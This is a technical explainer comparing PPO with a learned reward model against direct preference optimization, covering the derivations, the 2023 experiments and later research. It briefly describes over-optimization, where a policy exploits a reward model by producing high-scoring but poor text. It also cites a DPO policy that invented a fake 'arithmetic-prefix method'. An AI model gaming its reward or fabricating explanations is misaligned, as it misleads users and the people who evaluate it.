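# PPO with a reward model versus DPO: stability, compute, quality and reuse of the reward model

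## How a language model is trained on preferences

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers build one in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares how two models respond to an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, gives the right name but then continues with text about executive orders, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, names George W. Bush, gives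 the dates of his presidency and stops.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. People write good answers to a range of prompts, and the network continues training on next-token prediction, now using these prompts and answers. OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT set the pattern that most later work follows. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to help build it and used about 13,000 training prompts for SFT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

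Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is limited because it teaches the network to reproduce one particular answer, token by token, and nothing in the data marks any other answer as worse. Good examples are also hard to get. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people's relative judgements of responses are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Preference training starts from the SFT model and uses these judgements of whole responses to show it what to avoid as well as what to produce. The gain can be large. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to an SFT model of the same size about 73% of the time.

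In the pipeline that Lambert describes, preference training is now the second of three stages. The first, SFT, teaches format and basic instruction-following. Preference training, often called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. The third stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses a program to check the answer, for example by running tests on code. Preference training therefore matters most for tasks where a program can't check the answer.

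### Preference pairs and the reward model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. In one of Lambert's prompts, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. One response might tell the user to practise a few times and stop overthinking, while another might acknowledge the stress and suggest a single quick run-through before bed. Neither is incorrect, but most people would probably pick the second. Labels can also come from other language models or from votes on public web posts, both of which *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists as sources.

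Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. This produces many pairs with little effort, since a ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. Two labellers agreed on which response was better only about 73% of the time, so a usable model of preferences has to predict the probability that one response is preferred to another.

The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden numerical score, r, and that the chance of a judge preferring response 1 to response 2 is

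P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Take scores of 2 and 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, and 7.39 divided by their sum, 10.11, gives 0.73. The first response wins 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

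The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give 73%, just as 2 and 1 do, so a score of 2 has no meaning on its own. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a given prompt changes no prediction. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged 0. Assuming a single hidden score for each response is also a simplification. If half of all users prefer a blunt response and half prefer a warm one, the formula gives the two responses equal scores, as it would if no user had a preference.

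A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers usually start from the SFT model and remove its last layer, the one that converts the network's internal state into probabilities over the vocabulary. In its place they put a layer that outputs one number. The network then reads a prompt x with a response y and returns a score r(x, y). For each pair, with y_w the chosen response and y_l the rejected one, training lowers the loss

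loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

The reward model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the judge's label. If the reward model scores the chosen response 2 and the rejected one 1, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is about 1.31, and the correction to the network is larger.

Reward models overfit easily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their pairs together, the model overfit in a single pass, because pairs from one ranking share the same responses. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt in the same batch prevented this. They used a reward model of 6 billion parameters for policies of every size, up to 175 billion, since training a larger one could be unstable. To test how well such models generalise to new labellers, they split the labellers into five groups, trained on four and predicted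 the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for labellers whose judgements were in the training data. That is modest, but not far below the rate at which labellers agreed with one another.

### The objective that both methods share

From here on the language model in training goes by the name reinforcement learning gives it, the policy: a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. One might simply push the policy towards whatever scores highest. The trouble is that the reward model learned from a limited set of responses and is reliable only for text that resembles them. A policy under pressure to raise its score will sooner or later find text that scores well and reads badly, a failure known as over-optimization. Developers therefore keep a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model, and charge the policy for moving away from it:

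maximise: (expected reward) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's, and β is a constant that sets the strength of the penalty for moving. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate and also preserves variety, which stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

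The KL divergence is the average of the log-ratio log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over responses drawn from the policy. The objective can therefore be stated for each response as the score minus β times the log-ratio, as in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024). For example, a response with a log-ratio of 5 is about 148 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. If its score is 2.0 and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 and the net reward is 1.5.

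Suppose a second response has a slightly higher score, 2.2, but a log-ratio of 10. Its net reward is 1.2, so training favours the first response. With β lowered to 0.02, the value Ouyang and colleagues used, training favours the second, because the first response's net reward is 1.9 and the second's is 2.0. A smaller β lets the policy move further from its starting point to reach a higher score.

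Raising β did not reverse InstructGPT's drop in performance on some public tests, including the reading-comprehension sets SQuAD and DROP. Ouyang and colleagues tried values as high as 2.0, a hundred times the usual setting, on their smallest model, and the reward fell sharply. They recovered the lost performance by mixing some ordinary pretraining text into the updates.

### One step of PPO

Ordinary training would require differentiating a response's score with respect to the policy's parameters, but this isn't possible when the response is sampled as discrete tokens. Reinforcement learning instead samples several responses, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced and tested on simulated robots and Atari games,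 years before anyone applied it to chatbots.

The step begins with a batch of prompts. The policy generates a new response, called a rollout, to each prompt. Ouyang and colleagues sampled 512 rollouts per step and 256,000 in total, which took about 500 steps. The reward model assigns one score to each finished rollout. The reference model computes the probability of each token, and the training code subtracts the KL penalty token by token. Every rollout then has a net reward, such as the 1.5 above.

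A net reward of 1.5 is high for a prompt where the policy usually gets 1.1, but low for one where it usually gets 2. PPO therefore trains another network, the value model, to predict the reward still to come from a partial response. The advantage is the reward actually received minus the value model's prediction. If the value model predicted 1.1 from the prompt alone and the rollout received 1.5, the advantage for the whole rollout is 0.4.

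The value model also makes a prediction after every token, and this helps with a harder problem, which is to decide which of several hundred tokens earned the credit. For each token the code computes

δ = (reward at this token) + (predicted value after it) − (predicted value before it)

A token that raises the value model's prediction from 1.1 to 1.4, and receives no reward or penalty, has a δ of 0.3. A token's advantage is its own δ plus the δs of later tokens, usually with weights that shrink with distance. This calculation depends on the value model being roughly right. Training updates the value model alongside the policy to reduce the squared error of its predictions.

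Then comes the update. For each token PPO takes the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, the policy that produced the rollouts. With A for the advantage and ε for a small constant, usually 0.2, the quantity to maximise is

min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearer end of that range. Suppose the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.10. If its advantage is positive, the update raises that probability, but beyond 0.12 there is nothing more to gain. If the advantage is negative, the incentive to lower it runs out at 0.08. Taking the minimum keeps the formula pessimistic: when a change has made matters worse, the full loss counts and the clip does not hide it.

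Clipping matters because generating a batch of rollouts takes a lot of compute, so developers want to update the policy several times on each batch. Ouyang and colleagues split each batch of 512 into eight parts and updated the policy on each in turn, so by the eighth update the policy differed slightly from the one that had generated the rollouts. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2, but −0.39, worse than a random policy, without any clipping or penalty.

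The clip and the KL penalty both limit how much the policy changes. The clip limits the change in one step and resets with each batch, so hundreds of small steps can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty limits the total change because it is always measured from the same frozen reference model.

PPO on a learned reward thus needs four networks in play at once, here with their starting points in InstructGPT:

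| Network | Starting point | During PPO | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | SFT model | Changes at every update | Responses |
| Reference model | SFT model | Stays frozen | Token probabilities for the KL penalty |
| Reward model | Pretrained or SFT model, then training on preference pairs | Stays frozen | One score per response |
| Value model | Reward model | Changes at every update | Expected reward from a partial response |

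*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) lists three models and omits the reward model, which is reasonable when a program computes the reward.

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), partly to save memory. GRPO drops PPO's value model, which is typically the same size as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. It keeps PPO's clipping and the KL penalty.

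### DPO, and the difference between offline and online training

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, has the same objective but a much simpler procedure. They rewrote the reward model's loss as a loss on the policy itself, so the policy learns directly from the preference pairs, as a classifier would. Each update makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, with the reference model's probabilities as the baseline. DPO doesn't train a reward model or a value model, and the policy generates no responses during training.

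PPO and DPO differ in both the algorithm and the source of the responses, and much of the argument over them comes from confusing these two differences. Training is offline when it uses a set of responses fixed in advance, and online when it uses responses that the current policy has just generated. Standard DPO is offline. Its pairs often contain text from an earlier model or a different one, and the policy gets no feedback on what it would generate itself. Ivison and colleagues suggest that this may limit exploration and so hurt the result. PPO is online, and its reinforcement learning stage needs only prompts. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for this stage, none with a human label.

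DPO can also use fresh responses. In iterative DPO, a developer trains in rounds, each time sampling new responses from the latest policy and labelling new pairs. This training is semi-online because the responses are refreshed at intervals rather than after every update. PPO, in turn, is only partly online. Its rollouts are fresh, but its reward model learned from comparisons that people made earlier. In InstructGPT's case, these were mostly between responses from SFT models. As the policy moves away from those models, the reward model has to score text that is less and less like its training data. Ouyang and colleagues point out that a developer can collect new comparisons on the current best policy and train a new reward model on them, though this requires more human labelling.

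The choice between PPO with a reward model and DPO depends on stability, compute, quality and reuse of the reward model. Stability is how often training goes wrong, which can happen in PPO because its four networks depend on one another and in DPO because the policy is not trained on its own output. PPO needs more compute, since its extra networks take memory and its rollouts take time. Quality is a matter of which method produces the better model from the same starting point and the same preference data. Reuse matters because a reward model can in principle score responses from any policy, including future ones, and if it does that well, the resources used to build it are spread over every model it helps to train.

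## The case for training directly on preferences with DPO

The case for DPO rests partly on the claim that it works about as well as PPO with less compute, and partly on a mathematical argument. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective the two methods share has an exact solution, which gives one best policy for every reward function. Fitting a reward function to preference pairs therefore also determines the best policy, so a developer can fit the policy directly to those pairs instead.

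DPO appeared in May 2023. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that many groups were then struggling to build open versions of the full pipeline, and that most models described as aligned had only been through supervised fine-tuning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes several other attempts from the same period to avoid reinforcement learning. SLiC-HF penalises the policy until the log-probability of the chosen response exceeds that of the rejected one by a fixed margin, and adds a supervised term on a good answer. RRHF applies a similar penalty to ranked lists of responses, though it still uses a reward model to rank them. DPO stood out because its loss follows from the objective that PPO optimises.

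### From the shared objective to a loss on pairs

Take a single prompt x. The objective is the average, over the policy's responses, of the reward minus β times the log-ratio. Dividing by β and changing the sign turns this into something to minimise, the average of

log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), it can move inside the first logarithm:

log( π(y|x) / [ π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) ] )

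This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in square brackets, which is the reference model's probability for a response multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. The only trouble is that these products don't add up to 1 over all responses, so they aren't probabilities. Dividing each by their sum puts that right:

Z(x) = sum over all y of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

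Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reference model and the reward, but not on the policy, so bringing it in changes the quantity to minimise only by a constant. What remains is a true KL divergence. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and β is 0.1. The factors exp(r/β) are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, which sum to Z = 2.79. Dividing by Z gives the best policy's probabilities, 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, so the least likely response becomes the most likely. With β at 1, the probabilities change only slightly, to 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23.

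Researchers knew this formula before DPO but couldn't use it directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10²³⁵ responses of 50 tokens, too many to score. PPO avoids this sum by sampling responses and moving towards the solution in small steps.

Rafailov and colleagues ran the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

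r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is still there, but it is the same for every response to the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores. When one subtracts the score of the rejected response from that of the chosen one, the two β log Z(x) terms cancel:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( β log[ π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

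In the example, β times the log-ratio is −0.103, −0.003 and 0.097 for the three responses. These values differ from the original rewards, but the gaps between successive values are still 0.1, and only the gaps can be learned from preference data.

The last step puts the policy in training, π, in place of the unknown π*, and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the judge's label:

DPO loss = −log σ( β log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

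This is the reward model's loss from the previous section, with r(x, y) replaced by β times the log-ratio, which is the policy's implicit reward. Computing this reward requires only the probabilities that two networks assign to a response already in the dataset. Because training samples nothing, it doesn't need reinforcement learning to get around the impossibility of differentiating through sampled tokens. The core of the loss takes four lines of code. The same substitution works for rankings of more than two responses.

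The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues assumes that the SFT model writes both responses in each pair and then serves as the reference model. When another model wrote the pairs, they first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses to bring it closer to that text. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the equivalence between DPO and RLHF fails when the reference model favours the rejected response too strongly.

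### What one update does

Suppose that, partway through training, the chosen response in a pair has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one −3. The policy is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to produce the chosen response, and about a twentieth as likely to produce the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, a margin of 0.5. The implied probability that a judge prefers the chosen response is σ(0.5) ≈ 0.622, and the loss is −log 0.622 ≈ 0.474.

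The gradient of the loss shows how the pair changes the policy. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward, it is

−β × σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) × [ ∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x) ]

Training moves against the gradient, so the part in square brackets makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The σ term in the middle is a weight between 0 and 1. It is the probability that the implicit reward currently gives to the wrong ordering, here σ(−0.5), or 0.378. Four cases show how the weight behaves:

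| Log-ratio of chosen response | Log-ratio of rejected response | β | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| −3 | +2 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.079 | 0.076 |

The first row shows the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are the same network. A pair that the policy ranks wrongly, as in the third row, gets more weight in the gradient update than one it already ranks correctly.

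The last row uses a β of 0.5, the value that Rafailov and colleagues chose for summarisation. The policy has moved as far as in the second row, but the pair now has little influence left. β therefore limits how far the policy moves, as a KL penalty would, even though the loss has no separate penalty term. For the weight to fall to 5%, the gap between the two log-ratios has to reach about 29 when β is 0.1, but only about 6 when β is 0.5. A small β lets the policy move further from the reference model, as it does in PPO. Lambert points out that in DPO the dataset and β determine the target policy in advance, while PPO applies its penalty to each new batch of rollouts.

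Rafailov and colleagues also tried leaving the weight out. This removes the reference model, which enters the gradient only through the weight, and leaves an older method called unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. On Reddit posts, the resulting policy wrote the word "when" dozens of times in a row. A log-probability has no lower limit, so making the rejected response less likely always reduces the loss further, and this ends up damaging ordinary text too. In DPO, the weight shrinks the gradient as the margin between the two responses grows.

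The weight measures how badly the policy ranks a pair and doesn't reflect how strongly the judge preferred the chosen response. Lambert notes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO in this sense treats every pair alike, whether the chosen response was far better or barely better. The loss also depends only on the margin between the two responses, so the probability of the chosen response can fall during training as long as that of the rejected one falls faster.

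### A policy that doubles as a reward model

DPO writes the reward as β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form excludes no reward functions that matter, so DPO isn't solving a narrower problem than PPO. They call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, as when one scores two responses 102 and 101 and the other scores them 2 and 1. Equivalent functions predict the same preferences and have the same best policy, so it doesn't matter which one training finds. Every set of equivalent functions contains exactly one of this form, as long as β is positive and the reference model gives every response some probability above zero.

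The proof reuses the derivation. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward function gives another function in the same family, because β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt. The new function equals β times the log-ratio of the best policy. In the example with three responses, this means subtracting 0.103 from each reward.

The theorem concerns which reward functions a policy can represent, not which one a particular network will learn from a limited number of pairs. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) trained a DPO policy and an ordinary reward model on the same summarisation pairs, in the same order and with the same learning rate. DPO's implicit reward ranked held-out pairs less accurately than the reward model at all three model sizes and across four random seeds. The researchers suspect several causes, including that a reward model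 can change its score a great deal by adjusting one final layer, whereas DPO has to shift the probabilities of many tokens to do the same.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated why DPO's implicit reward is often less accurate than an ordinary reward model. They trained both kinds of reward from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a collection of response pairs with AI labels. The implicit reward was usually less accurate on new responses from the same source and on paraphrased or translated responses, but it did as well or better on mathematics and code. The researchers argue that the implicit reward depends on the particular tokens in a response, so raising it for one response may leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it. An ordinary reward model uses the network's internal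 representation, in which two paraphrases can lie close together.

Razin and colleagues found evidence against the idea that the implicit reward is weaker because the same network must be able to write good responses as well as recognise them. Their test used routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start, which are much easier to check than to find. The implicit reward told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the ordinary reward model's 98.0%, although its policy didn't produce a single correct route. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't guarantee that the two methods generalise alike. The implicit reward's weakness also affects the policy, because this reward only measures which responses the policy has made more likely.

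Rafailov and colleagues used the same algebra to explain why PPO can be unstable. Rewriting PPO's objective to match DPO's subtracts the term β log Z(x) from every reward, as a baseline for the prompt. Leaving it out doesn't change the best policy, but it makes the gradient noisy, because reward differences between prompts then obscure differences between responses. PPO's value model can supply the baseline, but it is a learned network and can be hard to train. Some earlier work instead used the score of one human-written response, which is a rough estimate. DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, so the baseline cancels exactly.

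The argument is mathematically correct, but its practical importance is less clear because Rafailov and colleagues reported no measurements of gradient noise or of the value model's errors. The argument also applies to PPO more than to reinforcement learning in general, since GRPO, which came a year later, doesn't use a value model.

### The experiments of 2023

The first experiment tested how well each method optimises the objective when the true reward is known. The policy, GPT-2-large, had to write positive completions of film reviews from openings of two to eight tokens. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward. The SFT model wrote four completions for each of 25,000 openings, and Rafailov and colleagues used the classifier's scores to form six preference pairs from each set of four. They did 22 training runs across the methods, varying how far each could move from the reference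 model, and measured the average true reward and the KL divergence every 100 steps.

DPO earned the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, beating even a version of PPO that received the classifier's own scores in place of a learned reward model. That version had no reward-model error, so its shortfall came from optimisation alone. This supports the argument that PPO is hard to run well. But since the two methods have the same best policy in theory, the gap reflects how far these particular PPO runs fell short, and better-tuned runs might have closed it. Rafailov and colleagues had already tried to improve theirs by normalising the rewards and adjusting the settings of an existing implementation.

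The second experiment used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human-written summaries and human preferences between pairs of summaries. The policies started from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, after supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO won 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the policy always picks its most probable token. At higher temperatures, which make the choice of tokens more random, PPO's win rate could drop to that of GPT-J without any fine-tuning, while DPO's fell much less.

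A lead of four points is small when a language model is the judge. Rafailov and colleagues checked GPT-4 against 25 volunteers, mostly computer science students at Stanford, who compared DPO's summaries with PPO's. The volunteers preferred DPO's in 58% of 272 judgements. GPT-4's preference depended on the wording of the prompt. It chose DPO's summary 47% of the time when told to consider only which one covered the important points better, and 54% when told to consider concision as well. Its choices with the second prompt agreed better with people's overall, and the main results rely on that prompt. The human result is therefore the stronger evidence, but it is imprecise. The margin of error would be about six points either way if all 272 judgements were independent, and it is somewhat larger because two volunteers judged each pair of summaries.

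The same two policies then summarised news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which neither had seen in training. At a temperature of 0, DPO's win rate against the reference summaries was 0.36 and PPO's was 0.26. At 0.25, the rates were 0.31 and 0.23. DPO transferred better than this PPO policy, even though PPO had also trained on extra unlabelled Reddit posts, but both policies lost most of their comparisons.

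The third test, dialogue, provides the weakest comparison with PPO. It used 170,000 conversations from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, each ending in two alternative responses and a human preference between them. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the chosen responses and then applied DPO. They tried a publicly available PPO model trained on the same dataset, but found no prompt or temperature at which it did better than the original Pythia-2.8B, so it could not provide a fair comparison. They instead compared DPO with Best-of-128, in which the fine-tuned model generates 128 responses and a reward model selects the one with the highest score. DPO matched or beat Best-of-128 and was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the dataset's chosen responses.

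Best-of-128 is a demanding baseline, but it involves no reinforcement learning, so its score doesn't show what a well-run PPO policy would have scored. The dataset's responses are also a modest standard. For example, the dataset's chosen response to a question asking for 7 plus 2 was "11". The DPO policy answered nine but added a long explanation of an "arithmetic-prefix method" it had made up, and GPT-4 preferred the dataset's wrong answer.

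No model in these experiments had more than 6 billion parameters, and Rafailov and colleagues left larger ones to future work. They tuned DPO very little, so they thought the results might understate its performance. Their settings worked for them immediately. According to Lambert, however, the field took months to find suitable data and settings, in particular surprisingly low learning rates, and the first popular DPO model, Zephyr-β, followed in October 2023.

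PPO may have had more to gain from tuning. Later implementations reversed the order on Reddit summaries. PPO won 62.3% of comparisons and DPO 52.6% in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024), and PPO was ahead at all three model sizes in *REBEL* (2024). On dialogue, *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) includes a new PPO run on the Helpful and Harmless data that also did poorly, so PPO's weak results there were not limited to one public model. A possible reason is that the Bradley–Terry model fits those preferences badly. The same paper derives upper limits on how far each method can fall short of the best policy. PPO's limit grows with the error in the reward model, while DPO's grows with the mismatch between the reference model and the model that wrote the responses. By that analysis, DPO has the advantage when the pairs come from its own reference model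 and a good reward model is hard to learn.

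## The case for a separate reward model and reinforcement learning

Fitting a reward model and then optimising against it with reinforcement learning often gives better results than DPO. This is hard to explain if DPO reaches the same optimum as PPO more directly, because the reward model learns only from the preference pairs and so can't contain anything about people's preferences that the pairs don't. By the data processing inequality, processing a dataset can lose information about its source but never add any. The rollouts in reinforcement learning add none either, because the policy generates them and the reward model scores them, with no new human judgements. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the better results in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

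### When both methods give the same policy

They begin by proving that the two methods produce the same policy if the reward model can represent exactly the same set of reward functions as the policy can through its implicit reward. Fitting the reward model selects the function in this set with the lowest loss on the preference pairs. DPO minimises the same loss over the same set, so its policy has that function as its implicit reward. The reinforcement learning stage then searches for the best policy for this reward, which, by the formula in the previous section, is the policy DPO has already found.

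The theorem holds for any number of pairs, regardless of how well they cover the possible responses. It assumes perfect optimisation at every stage. With a reference model, it also assumes that the network can represent the policy with the lowest DPO loss among all possible policies. The assumption that the reward model and policy have matching sets of functions is plausible, since developers often build both from the same network and change only the last layer for the reward model. If the two-stage method does better in practice, some assumption must fail, and the explanations below differ on which one.

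### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues looked for the failure with Pythia models trained on the TL;DR summaries. They used DPO as the optimiser throughout, so differences between the DPO and PPO algorithms could not affect the comparison. The offline version trained on the human preference pairs. For the online version, they fitted a reward model to the same pairs, starting from the same SFT model. They then sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, paired the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, and ran DPO on those pairs. They call this online DPO, but it samples only once, so it amounts to one round of iterative DPO.

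With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO won more often than offline DPO after the same number of training steps. A round of online DPO that started from the finished offline policy also improved it more than a second pass over the original pairs did. The reward model was trained on those same pairs, so it had evidently learned something from them that the policy had not. Poor tuning of offline DPO is unlikely to explain the gap, because the researchers tuned it extensively and got higher scores than earlier papers had.

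They then considered five explanations and found evidence against each:

| Proposed explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Fresh samples are valuable in themselves | Their labels come from a reward model that saw only the old pairs |
| Offline DPO fails to keep the policy near the reference model | Both versions had the same form of regularisation, and the gap remained |
| Extra samples make the optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the set of prompts barely raised the win rate |
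| Reward models make better use of varied data | A round after DPO still helped when every pair came from the SFT model |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses | They were already more accurate on familiar ones, which itself needs explaining |

This evidence is uneven. The argument against fresh samples is about the total amount of information and has little bearing on how easily a network can extract it. In the test with less varied data, a round of online DPO beat offline DPO only when it started from the DPO policy. When it started from the SFT model, it matched offline DPO.

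The explanation that survived is the generation–verification gap, which means that for many tasks, recognising a good response is easier than producing one. Checking a route through a maze only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas producing one requires knowing the right turn at every junction. If the rule for judging is simple, a reward model can learn it from fewer pairs than a policy would need to learn the task directly. Reinforcement learning then finds the behaviour that the rule rewards. The two-stage method therefore searches only among policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies.

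On this account, the theorem fails in practice because a reward model and a policy can represent the same preference without being equally easy to learn. Training tends to find simple functions first, and the same preference can be simple as a reward but complicated as a policy. A reward model gives one score to a finished response, while a policy has to assign the first token a probability that reflects everything that could follow it.

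Swamy and colleagues found some support for this by varying the size of the reward model. In picking the best of N summaries, a reward model much smaller than the policy did about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a larger one did no better. They also predicted that online DPO would lose its advantage if judging were no easier than writing, and they tested this in two ways.

In one test, the policy wrote two-word summaries, less than a tenth of the usual maximum length. With so few tokens there is little to plan, and online DPO improved on offline DPO by about one percentage point at most. The other test replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a metric that measures how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the same order. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it out. Online DPO brought no improvement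 in this test, but another pass of offline DPO helped slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

Both results fit the prediction, and the other explanations gave no particular reason to expect them. The ROUGE-L result is weaker evidence, since an inaccurate reward model would also bring no improvement, whatever the cause of its errors. A further prediction, still untested, is that the gap should close with unlimited data, because the pairs would eventually determine the right policy directly. When the researchers varied the amount of data, the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points. They suggest that summarisation needs far more pairs than the dataset contains.

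Razin and colleagues dispute part of this account. In their test with routes, the policy's implicit reward could tell correct answers from incorrect ones, but the policy could not generate correct answers. They prove that this is possible in general. The implicit reward can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ without the total probability of correct responses rising by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With a margin of 0.5 and β at 0.1, that factor is 148. If the reference model is right once in a billion attempts, this ranking can be perfect while the policy is still right only about once in seven million. The difficulty of generating correct responses therefore can't be the general reason why DPO's implicit reward is less accurate.

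Razin and colleagues tested their own explanation, that the implicit reward depends on particular tokens, using prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed. Both the ordinary reward model and the implicit reward learned to rank these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the ordinary reward model was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. It had learned which words to prefer, and the preference reversed when the words changed. Razin and colleagues accept that a generation–verification gap may still explain why the final policies differ, but they object to Swamy and colleagues also using it to explain the accuracy of the rewards.

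### Responses that the preference data doesn't cover

An earlier argument for PPO concerns responses that appear in no preference pair. In 2024, Xu and colleagues presented a theorem with two parts. Every policy that PPO can reach by optimising a reward model with the lowest possible loss also has the lowest possible DPO loss. The reverse is false: some policies with the lowest DPO loss are out of PPO's reach. The first part follows from the algebra behind DPO. The second rests on an example with three possible responses, A, B and C, and a single preference pair, in which A is chosen over B:

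| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy with the lowest DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives A the probability a and B the probability b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). It reaches its minimum of zero whenever b is zero and a is positive. C doesn't appear in the loss, so DPO may leave 90% of the probability on a response that nobody has judged. PPO can't do this, because its best policy multiplies each reference probability by some factor, so C, which has a reference probability of zero, stays at zero.

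The example depends on C's reference probability being zero. A language model's last layer gives every token some positive probability, so a real reference model gives every response some positive probability too. Suppose instead that C has a reference probability of 0.01, and A and B have 0.495 each. Let β be 0.1, and let the reward model score A at 1 and B at 0. The reward model's loss on the preference pair is the same whatever C scores. If C scores 0, the best policy produces it about once in a million responses. If C scores 1.61, the best policy produces it 90% of the time, and PPO training pushes the policy toward the same bad outcome as DPO.

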